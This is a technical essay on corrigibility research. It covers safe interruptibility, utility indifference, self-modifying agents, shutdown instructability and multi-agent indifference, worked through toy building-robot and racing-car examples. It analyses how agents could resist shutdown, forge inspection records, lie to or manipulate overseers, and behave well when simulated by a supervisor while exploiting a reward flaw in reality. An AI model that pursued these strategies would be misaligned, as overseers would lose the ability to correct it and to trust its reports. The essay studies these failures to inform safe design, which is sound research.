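Empirical Sarsa may also fail to ever settle on a policy. In one example, action 1 is worth 2, and a modification replaces action 3 with a bad action only if the agent is certain to choose action 3. While the agent is not certain to choose action 3, that action looks better than action 1. Once it is certain, the modification starts and the value of action 3 drops to −0.8.

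All these experiments use tiny worlds, and the largest networks in them have two hidden layers of 100 units each. Size is not the only obstacle to applying the results to language models, because developers who train those models by reinforcement learning mostly use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by comparing Q-values. A2C is one of these methods, and it pressed the button. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, in a game with three options worth 1, 0 and −1, where a modification favoured whichever options the agent was least likely to choose. The evolution strategy learned to allow for this and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the first option and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the first two options and had the worst average, −0.54. Langlois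 and Everitt left its behaviour for later work to explain, and Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether designers can easily make such methods safely interruptible.

### The manager, the worn gear and the intruder

Q-learning goes wrong with the whisky for the same reason it behaves well with the off switch. In both cases, something replaces the action the agent selected, and the learning rule does not depend on who or what replaced it.

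Suppose the building robot can save crane time worth 0.1 by driving through wet concrete, which will clog its steering so that many of its commands produce the wrong moves. The office block would then be worth 6 instead of 10. If the robot learns only from the moves its wheels actually make, it values the shortcut at 10.1 and the dry route at 10, and drives through the concrete. It also has no reason to lock its control cabin against an intruder who might take over the crane. Locking the cabin would keep out the manager too, so designers can't simply train the robot to protect its controls.

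Langlois and Everitt suggest recording the action that really happened when an overseer steps in, and the action that the agent selected when anything else interferes. For example, after drinking the whisky, the agent may select "right" but stumble down. If its records show "down", it learns only that going down leads away from the gold, and it still expects going right to work. If they show "right", it learns that selecting "right" mostly fails after a drink, which gives it a reason to avoid the whisky. Under this scheme, the agent would take damage to itself into account but remain indifferent to oversight. The proposal is based on their theory, and they did not test it.

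On the building site, the engineers could record the manager's radio commands as the robot's own moves and attribute every other discrepancy to the world. The robot would then learn to avoid wet concrete and would still let the manager take over. But the engineers have to sort the causes correctly in advance, and mistakes in either direction bring back one of the original problems. If an intruder steals the manager's radio, his commands are also recorded as the robot's own moves, so the robot has no reason to guard the radio. If the manager cuts the power at the main fuse instead, the records show that the robot selected "lift" and nothing happened, which gives the robot a reason to guard the fuse box.

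The method also requires that the modification depend only on the current situation and the action the agent selects in it. The agent can then learn what usually follows when it selects "right" in a given cell. But a supervisor might first simulate the agent's policy elsewhere and block its real actions if it misbehaves in the simulation. The result of selecting "right" in this cell would then depend on what the agent would do in other cells, which the agent couldn't learn from the outcomes in this cell alone.

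Orseau and Armstrong intended to restrict interruptions of their agent. They suggest, for example, that an interruption might require a digitally signed message. This is a sensible precaution, but it is the agent's only protection. If someone gets around it, the agent has learned nothing that would help it escape or raise the alarm. It could perhaps learn to tell the manager from an intruder, but a Q-learning robot would gain nothing by doing so, since it values the crane at 10 whoever is in control.

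Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when an adversary is present alongside the agent and its operator. They found that the more likely the agent is to follow the best policy in the long run, the less likely it is to escape from a dangerous situation the adversary has created. Earlier work on safe interruptibility avoided this trade-off by assuming that the agent perceives its surroundings perfectly.

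### Agents that damage themselves

The whisky acts on the agent through the world. An agent that can edit its own program has a more direct way to damage itself, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* sets out when it would do so. In that model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. This exaggerates how freely a real system could change itself. Three types of agent differ in how they evaluate such a change:

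| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Whatever policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a goal that counts every outcome as perfect (Theorem 14 of that paper). Everitt, Filan and their co-authors imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The program types a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens, and after that it only has to make sure nobody changes the utility back.

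The ignorant agent is the closest to the Q-learning robot. It predicts the future as if its present policy will choose all its later actions, so changing that policy makes no difference to the prediction. If the building robot deleted its steering program, the value of the office block would fall from 10 to 3, but an ignorant robot expects 10 whether it deletes the program or keeps it. Theorem 15 proves that, in general, the ignorant agent assigns the same value to every possible change to itself. It does not aim to harm itself, but it may do so by accident or when breaking a tie. If deleting the program also freed memory that helped with the deliveries, the robot would delete it.

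Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that such an agent could model self-modification accurately and still choose actions by a formula that ignores its effects. This closely resembles effective disbelief. Making the robot careful would therefore require changing how it chooses actions, not just teaching it more about its own program.

The realistic agent makes that change. It expects 10 from keeping the steering program and 3 from deleting it, so it keeps the program. The chess program leaves its utility function alone for the same reason, since a later self satisfied with any result would lose games. Theorem 16 shows that an agent that starts out acting optimally in this way will replace its policy only with others that do equally well by its original goal. It can still make useful changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Designers who penalised all self-modification to prevent self-damage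 would lose those changes too, and a penalty with exactly the right exceptions may be hard to write.

However, a realistic agent uses the same calculation to protect its goal as to protect its steering, so it resists a switch to the clinic just as an ordinary maximiser does. The theorems cover only changes that the agent makes to itself, but Everitt, Filan and colleagues expect the same resistance when designers try to correct a badly specified goal. They also expect a realistic agent to remove some features that its designers added on purpose. For example, designers may make the agent occasionally try random actions so that it keeps learning. This usually lowers its expected utility, so the agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

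## Does an indifferent agent keep its overseers informed?

People can make up for much of what an indifferent agent neglects if they find out about it. A manager who learns that the stop button's cable has frayed can call an electrician, and if she learns that the cranes have no stop function, she can keep people away from them. So it matters whether the building robot would tell the manager about such problems.

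Honesty here can mean that an agent has no reason to deceive its overseers, or that it has a reason to volunteer what they need to know. Soares and colleagues list not deceiving people and reporting broken safety measures as separate properties of a corrigible agent.

### Keeping quiet about the cable

Suppose the robot notices on Monday that the cable will fail by Wednesday. An electrician is due on Tuesday and will replace it without interrupting the work, unless she finds a recent inspection certificate. Forging a certificate or reporting the fault to the manager would each use crane time worth 0.01. As before, the finished block is worth 10, shutdown is worth 2, and there is a one in five chance that the manager presses a working button.

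An ordinary maximiser expects a utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 if the electrician replaces the cable, and 9.99 if it forges the certificate. It therefore forges the certificate, and would do so as long as forging reduced its utility by less than 1.6. The indifferent robot expects 10 if it does nothing and 9.99 if it forges, so it doesn't forge. But it also expects only 9.99 if it reports the fault. If no electrician is due, it therefore doesn't report the fault, and the manager finds out when she presses the button and it doesn't work.

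She could ask the robot whether the button works. A true answer and a false one take equally long to give, so the robot has no preference between them. But if replacing the cable would close the site for half a day, the robot would lose perhaps 0.5 by answering truthfully. The correction term compensates only for presses of the button, so it doesn't make up this loss, and the robot has a reason to lie.

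The original correction term can even give the robot a reason to hide things from the manager. Suppose the robot decides at the start of the job what its weekly reports will cover. It has an even chance of finding a shortcut that leaves out the fire doors, which U_N wrongly scores as an improvement. The block is worth 12 to the robot if it finds the shortcut and 8 if it doesn't, and the manager will press the button to stop the job if she reads about the shortcut. If the reports cover the shortcut, the only jobs without a press are the ones worth 8. If they don't, nobody presses the button and the average is 10, so the robot would give up almost 2 to keep the manager from knowing.

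This case is the same as the one where an arm presses the button on heads, except that the manager presses it. By the same arithmetic, the robot has a reason to tell her about anything that is a disaster according to U_N, if the news would make her press the button. She therefore hears about problems that U_N correctly scores as bad, but misses the ones where U_N is wrong.

The counterfactual version of the method, which Carey and Everitt call *causal indifference*, removes this motive. If something holds the button up, the block is worth 10 on average whatever the reports leave out. (Taylor's agent may still want to talk the manager out of pressing, because it has odd beliefs about how a press relates to people's intentions, as *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* explains.) But causal indifference gives the robot no reason to report the frayed cable if the robot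 expects the button to work or fail in the same way whatever the manager knows. It does give the robot a reason to repair any part it would need in order to obey.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt set out what an overseer needs to stay in control. Their *shutdown problem* has five parts, each of which can influence the next: the system's first decision, the human's request, the system's second decision, whether the system really shuts down, and how well things go for the human, measured as a utility where zero is neutral. A system counts as shut down only if any subagents have stopped too.

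In Carey and Everitt's running example, developers have trained a chatbot to keep people talking. Half of its users gain 1 from a conversation, the other half lose 1, and stopping is worth 0 to everyone. A chatbot that doesn't interfere with users' judgement and stops when they ask is worth 1/2 on average. A second chatbot manipulates all its users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them, then does the opposite of what they ask. It is also worth 1/2 on average, but its users have lost control of it, and it would fail all of them if they came to care only about being obeyed.

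To rule out the second chatbot, Carey and Everitt define *shutdown instructability*, which has three parts:

- *Obedience.* If someone requests shutdown, the system certainly shuts down. This includes requests that nobody would make in practice.
- *Vigilance.* The human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she would expect to do better with the system off than with it on. She may also request it more often than that.
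- *Caution.* Shutting the system down would not leave the human below the neutral level on average.

The third part is needed because, if the robot always had a load of steel hanging over the street, the manager would rarely be better off stopping it. She could then be perfectly vigilant without ever pressing the button.

Together, the three parts guarantee that the system does the human no harm on average (Proposition 6). A vigilant human asks the system to stop whenever she would be better off with it off, and an obedient system stops. In all other situations, letting it continue is at least as good for her as stopping it. She therefore does at least as well overall as she would by always shutting it down, and caution means that always shutting it down is no worse than neutral.

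The guarantee depends on the human as well as the machine. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis, explicitly requires the system to be obedient and cautious and the overseer to be vigilant. In a comment on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, Carey contrasts this with the usual understanding of corrigibility, which requires the AI to abstain from manipulation.

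A system that never manipulates anyone may still leave its overseer too poorly informed to be vigilant. A shutdown instructable system, in turn, may manipulate people if it does enough good at the same time. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would leave it running because she is still better off that way.

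### What Proposition 16 assumes

Carey and Everitt then ask when utility indifference produces this kind of control. Their answer, Proposition 16, has four conditions:

1. Any policy whose first decision is best for U_N, given that no shutdown request comes, leaves the human vigilant.
2. After any such first decision, the system can still obey every request that people actually make.
3. Whatever the system does, there is some chance of a request and some chance of no request.
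4. Whatever the system does, shutting it down leaves the human no worse off than neutral on average.

If all four hold, and U_S includes a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, a utility-indifferent system is *weakly* shutdown instructable. "Weakly" means it obeys the requests people actually make, but perhaps not others.

The proof takes vigilance directly from the first condition and caution from the fourth, so it only has to show that the system obeys, which follows from the size of the penalty. The proposition therefore shows that an indifferent system is safe if people are already well enough informed and the system's pursuit of U_N doesn't change that, but not that indifference keeps people informed. Carey and Everitt are open about this and call the condition a "bridging assumption".

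The corresponding result for causal indifference, Proposition 17, drops the third condition and requires only that some obedient policy exists, because a causally indifferent system prepares for a request. But it still assumes that the system's best policy leaves the human vigilant.

The first condition is sometimes plausible. On a small site where the manager can see every crane from her hut, she may know enough whatever the robot does. The robot may also tell her a good deal in order to get the office block built, since she orders the concrete and needs to know how much the robot has used. But where U_N is wrong, a robot pursuing it has no particular reason to send her the right information.

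A commenter on *the shutdown problem three theorems* thinks designers should want to preserve the causal link between bad outcomes and presses of the shutdown button, and that the probability of a press matters much less. If an agent has hidden its button and then notices that everybody is unhappy but nobody can reach the button, the commenter would want the agent to press it. Indifference makes the agent stop caring about the probability of a press, but it does nothing to maintain the link.

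### Manipulation as a by-product

An appendix to the 2023 paper contains an example in which the first condition fails. A person is equally likely to want a system running or to want it off. If she wants it running, each job it does is worth 1 to her. If she wants it off, a job loses her 3. Left alone, she asks for shutdown exactly when she wants it. The system can manipulate her first, and then there is an even chance that she fails to ask when she should. (The appendix's formulas don't match its description in words, and the thesis repeats them. These payoffs fit the description and give the published average of −1/4.)

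| | Wants it running (1/2) | Wants it off, asks anyway (1/4) | Wants it off, may be talked out of asking (1/4) | Average for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulation | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1/4 |

The system's normal reward is 1 for continuing, plus a small amount γ if it manipulates the person. Before the request, a utility-indifferent system maximises its normal reward conditional on no request being made, so it manipulates her to gain γ, however small γ is. After the request, it obeys whatever she asks. A causally indifferent system does the same, since it also gains γ and loses nothing. She would have done better to turn either system off at the start.

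Neither system manipulates her to avoid shutdown, because indifference has removed that motive. But the manipulation also brings in γ, and it harms her judgement as a side effect that the system doesn't count. For instance, a chatbot might flatter users because flattery prolongs conversations, and those users might then be slower to notice that it is wasting their time.

The same figures apply to an agent that merely keeps quiet. Suppose the building robot has a fault in half of all jobs, the manager spots half the faults herself, and γ is the crane time the robot saves by not writing a report. Her average is again 1/2 if the robot reports its faults and −1/4 if it doesn't.

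If she knew that the robot never reported faults, she could still be vigilant. If she saw nothing wrong, she would calculate that letting it continue was worth (1/2 × 1 − 1/4 × 3) ÷ 3/4 = −1/3 to her, so she would stop it. She would therefore stop every job and average 0. Carey and Everitt note more generally that a person can be vigilant with any amount of information, but that knowing more about what the system will do lets her request shutdown less often.

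Vigilance also doesn't require that she learn about every fault, so an agent that ensured vigilance could still leave her much less informed than she would like. If only one job in ten had a fault, then after seeing nothing wrong she would expect (0.9 × 1 − 0.05 × 3) ÷ 0.95, or about 0.79, from letting the robot continue. She would be right to leave it running and would count as vigilant, although in one job in 20 she would lose 3 because of a fault that the robot knew about. Her average would be 0.75, compared with 0.9 if the robot reported every fault.

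### Misbehaving in plain sight

An experiment by Langlois and Everitt on learners that ignore changes to their actions provides some evidence on the other side. In their test world, Simulation-Oversight, an agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of what it chose. In either place, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. The agent can also abort, which earns −3.

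Each time before the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces it to abort the real task. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms for 10 million steps each and repeated the training 100 times. Each algorithm learned the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
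|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8, but none of the algorithms learned to do this. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value the real exploit at 3, as if no supervisor existed, so they attempt it and the supervisor catches them. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the supervisor when it makes its first choice, and mostly stays in simulation, where nobody intervenes. The evolution strategy behaves well when the supervisor is simulating it and exploits the flaw when the task is real.

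Langlois and Everitt conclude that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are "arguably the most preferable agents" despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. This seems right. The Q-learning agent's supervisor has to abort nearly every real task and will presumably check the reward function, while the evolution strategy's supervisor sees a record of perfect behaviour and has no reason to change anything.

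However, the Q-learning agent doesn't tell anyone about the flaw. The supervisor finds it by running the simulation, and only because exploiting the flaw earns more there than completing the task. Suppose the simulated exploit took a little extra effort and earned −0.1 instead of 1. A Q-learning agent would then complete the task in simulation, because 0 is more than −0.1, and exploit the flaw in reality for 3. It would pass every check with the same policy as the evolution strategy, although nothing in its learning rule rewards it for fooling the supervisor.

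An agent that ignores oversight has no reason to behave differently just because someone is testing it, but it may do so if the test differs from the real task in a way that affects its reward. Its behaviour in realistic tests is therefore better evidence of how it will behave on the real task than the behaviour of an agent trying to pass them. The supervisor can also improve a test without giving such an agent a reason to evade it, whereas the evolution strategy would adapt to each new test it trained on.

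Carey and Everitt divide the remaining work similarly. They suggest indifference methods for discouraging lying and other methods for keeping people informed, such as training a system to spell out the consequences of its plans, or having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the person who must approve it. On the building site, a manager with an indifferent robot would do well to inspect the button's cable herself. She will probably see the fraying if the cable runs along a wall, since the robot has no reason to cover it up, but she will need another way to find out if the cable runs under a concrete floor.

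## Does indifference survive when interventions or agents are combined?

A real building site would have several robots and several ways of interfering with each. The manager might stop a robot on the same day that an engineer resets its ground data, or change its goal and then change it again a month later. The corrections described so far mostly handle one intervention on one agent. To say that indifference *composes* could mean that it survives several interventions on one agent, repeated changes to an agent's goal, several agents working side by side, or the use of several indifference methods in one design.

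### Two interventions on one robot

Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the building robot, a shutdown 2, a belief reset 6, and both interventions together 1. The designers consider each intervention by itself, so they add 8 for a shutdown and 4 for a reset.

| What happens | Value without corrections | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shutdown only | 2 | 8 | 10 |
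| Reset only | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 8 + 4 | 13 |

The robot is indifferent to either intervention alone, but it gains 3 if both happen. Once an engineer has reset it, it would give up almost 3 to get itself shut down.

The robot's expected utility is 10 + 3 × (the chance of both). The separate chances of a reset and a shutdown cancel out, as the designers intended, but the chance of both remains. If resets happen on half of all jobs and shutdowns independently on a fifth, the robot expects 10.3. If it can make every shutdown fall on a job with a reset, it expects 10.6. Neither intervention has become more common, so checking only how often each one happens would not reveal the change.

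To see when separate corrections add up, write V for the value with no intervention, V_A and V_B for the values with one, and V_AB for the value with both. The robot's total after both is:

V_AB + (V − V_A) + (V − V_B)

This equals V only if:

V − V_AB = (V − V_A) + (V − V_B)

Indifference survives both interventions only if their combined loss equals the sum of their separate losses. In the example, the separate losses are 8 and 4, but the combined loss is only 9, since a stopped robot has little use for ground data. The corrections would preserve indifference if the outcome under both interventions were worth −2. If it were worth −5, perhaps because a robot with the wrong data puts its load down over the gas main, the total with the corrections added would be 7, and the robot would resist a second intervention after the first.

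Corrections produce especially large errors when one intervention is a backup for another. Pulling the main fuse stops the robot just as the button does, so a shutdown is worth 2 whether the manager uses the button, the fuse or both. With a correction of 8 for each, using both is worth 2 + 8 + 8 = 18, so the robot has a reason to get her to use both. If the designers include no correction for the fuse, the robot has a reason to lock the fuse box, as in Taylor's second problem. They could instead use a single correction for being stopped by any means, but they would have to specify all the means.

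If *n* interventions can interact in any way, each combination may need its own correction, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1. That is 3 corrections for two interventions, 7 for three and 1,023 for ten. If the order also matters, there are 9,864,100 possible sequences of up to ten different interventions. If only pairs interact and the order doesn't matter, ten interventions need 55 corrections, one for each intervention and one for each pair.

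The agent doesn't need a list of all these figures, because it can calculate each correction as V minus the value of whatever has happened. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* does this when reward and policy change simultaneously, using one compensatory reward for the whole difference. But the agent still has to estimate the value of every combination it might face. The number of cases grows in the same way in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which uses a different design where an agent consists of subagents, one for each sequence of instructions that people might send. A single yes-or-no instruction each day for 30 days would require over a billion subagents.

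### One change after another

Interventions made in sequence cause less trouble if each correction is calculated from the agent's value after the previous intervention. Suppose the engineer resets the robot first, which lowers its value from 10 to 6, so the correction is 4. If the manager then stops it, its value falls from 6 to 1, so the correction is 5 instead of 8. The robot's final value plus the two corrections is 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, the value it started with. In the opposite order, the corrections are 8 and 1, and the total is still 10.

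The same cancellation works for any number of goal changes. *Double Corrigibility* shows that the expected compensation over a chain of changes is the value of keeping the first goal minus the value of the last. Suppose the office block is worth 10, a clinic 4 and a car park 7. The robot gains 6 in compensation for switching to the clinic and loses 3 for switching from there to the car park, so it ends with 7 + 3 = 10. Guaranteeing a finite total in every case would require limits on the utility functions and some discounting of the future.

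Designers also have to apply the corrections in the right order. Armstrong's 2010 method makes the two outcomes of a chance event equally valuable on average. Suppose the reset on Thursday and the shutdown on Friday each have an even chance of taking effect, with the values in the table above. If the designers correct for the shutdown first, every outcome is worth 10 without a reset and 6 with one. Adding 4 to the outcomes with a reset then makes every outcome worth 10.

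If the designers correct for the reset first, they compare an average value of 6 without it to 3.5 with it, and add 2.5 to the outcomes with a reset. When they then correct for the shutdown, every outcome is worth 10 without a reset and 8.5 with one, so the robot resists the reset. The designers therefore have to start with the last event and work backwards.

The repair that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested for a single scheduled switch leaves the robot a small fraction ε of each new goal's value, and these amounts add up over a chain of switches. If every goal is worth about 10 and ε is 0.001, each change gives the robot an extra 0.01. A robot that could influence the manager would have a reason to make her change its goal as often as possible.

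### Two racing cars

In *Indifference*, Armstrong (2019) extended corrective rewards to repeated changes to an agent's goals and to several agents at once, using mathematics he developed with Henrik Åslund. He wanted to allow repeated changes because people are unlikely to get the goals right in only two tries.

In his example, two self-driving cars are training for a race on a tropical track, but they practise on a cold one where ice sometimes forms. When a car skids, its controller brakes it remotely and corrects its reward so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice, which would slow it down in the tropics. Car 2 discovers that it can force Car 1 onto the ice. The controller then brakes Car 1, so Car 2 will probably win. Car 1 loses no reward, so it doesn't try to stay off the ice, but it eventually learns to force Car 2 onto the ice too.

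Each car is indifferent to its own braking but gains when the other brakes. The correction also makes a car easier to attack, because a car without it would try to get out of the way.

Agents that don't compete can acquire the same motive by trading with each other. Suppose the crane robot is indifferent to being stopped, and there is a one in five chance that the manager will stop it. The digger robot offers it a bet that pays the crane robot 1 if it keeps running and takes 9 from it if it stops. The crane robot accepts because it ignores the cases in which it stops. The digger robot expects to gain 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. It will be better off by 10 if the manager stops the crane robot than if she doesn't, so it now has a reason to make her stop it.

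Armstrong's solution is to correct both cars whenever the controller brakes either of them. Winning is worth 1, and Car 2 has a 40% chance of winning an ordinary race.

| | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in an ordinary race | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Expected reward once the controller brakes Car 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint correction | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Neither car now gains by forcing itself or the other onto the ice, or by keeping either of them off it.

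In the general version, a set of switches determines every agent's reward function, and all the agents can see the switches. At each step, each agent receives a correction:

(what it would expect under the previous settings) − (what it expects under the present ones)

Both expectations assume that all the agents behave optimally for these reward functions. Armstrong proves that each agent then does best by acting as if the present settings were permanent, even if they change at every step. Its expected future reward is also the same as if the settings never changed again. The proof works backwards from the last step, just as the correct order for Thursday's reset and Friday's shutdown starts with Friday.

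The result requires finite expected rewards and agents that can compute their own part of the joint optimum. Armstrong leaves open what "optimal" means when agents have different goals. One candidate is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The agents may disagree about probabilities, but each agent's correction must use that agent's own estimates. An agent that can't see the switches can use its best guess about which reward function applies.

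The joint correction also makes an agent neglect the consequences of interventions on other agents, as well as on itself. Suppose the manager might stop the digger robot halfway through a trench, which would then collapse and delay the office block if it were unsupported. A crane robot with a joint correction expects to lose nothing if this happens, so it has no reason to support the trench beforehand or warn anyone.

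In a comment on Armstrong's post, David Manheim, who has studied how AI systems can fail when they interact, asked how designers would notice less obvious tricks of this kind. He also saw the example as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once someone optimises it. Armstrong disagreed, replying that ordinary indifference does exactly what its designers built it to do and that "mutual indifference has to be specifically designed for." When Manheim suggested that a real fix should also help with other ways in which agents exploit each other, Armstrong asked whether his design didn't already stop them from exploiting interruptions.

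Manheim agreed that the method was a step in the right direction, but thought it assumed too much. Designers have to know a great deal about every agent to compute the corrections, so an agent that joins later could break the others' indifference. They also have to predict how each agent would reason in situations that never happen. And an agent's best policy may change with the reward the designers are computing, so the calculation may never reach a stable answer. Armstrong partly anticipates this objection in his post, where he acknowledges that the expectations in the formula contain "a whole theory of counterfactuals", which he doesn't supply.

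A numerical example confirms the objection about later arrivals. Suppose a third car joins the race, so that Car 2's chance of winning is now 0.3, or 0.5 if the controller brakes Car 1. If the designers keep the old correction of −0.6, braking Car 1 leaves Car 2 with −0.1 instead of 0.3, so Car 2 will make an effort to keep Car 1 off the ice. Changing the correction to −0.2 makes Car 2 indifferent again. But if the third car has no correction of its own, it gains by forcing either of the others onto the ice, and neither will try to escape.

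### Several learners

Agents can also learn this pattern through trial and error. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The cars gain reward for arriving quickly and lose reward for getting too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can't slow down even when he sees snow. According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single learner would not prevent this.

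The single-learner definition asks whether an agent ends up with the best policy for a world without interruptions. With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and their learning may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by two conditions on the learning process:

- The agents keep trying every action in every situation, even as the chance that an interruption takes effect rises towards 1.
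- Given the agents' current estimates, the situation and the action, the chance of an interruption makes no difference to the next update of those estimates.

These conditions don't guarantee that learning leads to the same outcome. Interruptions may still push the agents into some situations more often than others, which can favour one equilibrium over another.

Theorem 1 shows that the agents can meet the first condition if they reduce their random exploration slowly enough. In one schedule, both the exploration rate and the chance that an interruption fails shrink in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far. If both constants of proportionality are 1, then after a million steps the agents still explore about 7% of the time and interruptions fail about 7% of the time. The proof covers the case where an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, so a faster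 schedule may be enough in practice.

The second condition depends partly on the learning rule. A rule is *neutral* if neither the update nor the experience it uses depends on the chance of interruption, once the situation, the agents' estimates and everyone's actions are fixed. Q-learning and the corrected version of Sarsa are neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't.

Agents must also know what the other agents did. *Joint action learners* observe everyone's actions and estimate the value of each combination. They are dynamically safely interruptible if they use a neutral rule and explore enough (Theorem 2). Given everyone's actions, the reward and the next situation don't depend on whether a person forced any of those actions.

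Keeping these estimates takes a lot of memory, since ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 combinations of actions in every situation. The agents must also choose actions without relying on predictions of what the others will do. Such predictions would let the interruptions influence their choices again, and El Mhamdi and colleagues say the definition would then have to cover the predictions too.

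*Independent learners* track only their own actions, and Theorem 3 shows that a neutral rule isn't enough to make them indifferent to interruptions. The proof uses a game in which two agents each pick 0 or 1 and earn 1 if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to pick 0 and the second to pick 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 and acts at random 10% of the time. Without interruptions, it picks 0 in 5% of rounds, so the first agent earns 1 in 5% of the rounds where it picks 0. If interruptions take effect 90% of the time, the first agent earns 1 in only 0.5% of those rounds. It can't attribute the change to the interruptions because it doesn't track the second agent's actions, so it lowers its estimate of the reward for picking 0.

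Theorem 4 shows that the property is restored if every agent is told, after each step, whether anyone was interrupted, and all of them discard the steps where someone was. In the matching game, the agents again match in 5% of the remaining rounds. Discarding these steps doesn't mislead the agents because whether an interruption happens depends on the situation and the actions, not on what follows from them. If designers instead deleted every step that led to a particular place, the agents would conclude that they could never get there.

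The theorems cover agents that store their estimates in tables and can observe all of a finite world. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work, and warn that a network might overfit to the situations that interruptions put the agents in. Even where the theorems apply, Bob's car discards every step on which Adam brakes, so it learns nothing from those steps about how much room it needs when he does.

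### Does corrigibility compose?

The most direct negative answer is about agents that aren't indifferent. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) state in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that "corrigibility is not compositional." Each of their agents is unsure whether its planned action would be good, and can act, switch itself off or wait for a person to decide. An agent counts as corrigible if it does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching itself off. It often does, because the person will probably block a harmful action.

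They illustrate the problem with two nations whose AI systems respond to a threat to undersea cables. One system's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system waits when the other is off, because waiting yields 5 and acting yields 4. If it expects the other to act, it acts too, because acting then yields 3 and waiting yields 2. Both systems waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting without permission.

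In Agrawal and colleagues' main model, everyone receives the same payoff, though the agents may have different beliefs about it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility composes if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, so any number of agents that would each wait alone will also wait in a group (Theorem 2). This can fail when the values don't add (Theorem 3). For example, suppose an agent waits as long as its average estimate of its action's value is between −0.5 and 0.5. Its estimate is 0.4, but if another agent also acts, the two actions together produce a bonus of 0.15. This raises the first agent's estimate to 0.55, so it acts without asking.

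Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge", which is a little too strong, because a small departure from additivity affects only agents already close to their limit. If the other agent acted, an agent with an estimate of 0.2 would raise it to 0.35 and still wait.

The additive condition resembles the one for the building robot's two corrections, but the theorem doesn't apply to indifferent agents. Agrawal and colleagues' agents wait because the person's decision gives them information, whereas an indifferent robot won't give up anything for information that matters only if it is stopped. The racing cars are more direct evidence about utility indifference. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), also studies agents that defer because they are uncertain, and includes a cybersecurity case in which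 only the defending agent, not its adversary, has to be corrigible.

### Putting several methods into one design

Armstrong and O'Rourke say their indifference methods "can be combined", for example in a seamless transition to an event-dependent reward. This works because their theorem about corrective rewards holds for any two reward functions, including ones another method produced. But the designers have to feed the result of one method into the next, because adding the methods separately can go badly wrong.

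Suppose they are training the building robot for later work on a hill, but the training site has a 50% chance of flooding. They want it to act as if floods never happen, so they set its reward to zero whenever the site floods. They also plan to switch it from the office block to the clinic on Thursday. The block is worth 10 and the clinic 4, with or without a flood.

If the designers calculate the correction for the switch from these full values, it is 10 − 4 = 6. But the robot receives the clinic's 4 only if the site stays dry, which is worth 2 on average, so it expects 8 in total. Now suppose that before Thursday it can remove the pumps, which would make the clinic worthless in a flood. Removing them lowers the clinic's full value to 2 and raises the correction to 8. The robot still expects 2 from the clinic itself, so its total rises to 10. The designers wanted the robot to ignore floods,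 but this correction gives it a reason to make them more damaging.

They should apply the zero first. The block is then worth 5 and the clinic 2, so the correction is 3, and the robot expects 5 whatever it does with the pumps.

The new reward must also be one the robot can't rig, because a corrective reward doesn't restrain the robot after the switch. If the concert venue switched its robot to the original entrance and bar rewards together, the robot would start giving everyone a wristband right after the switch.

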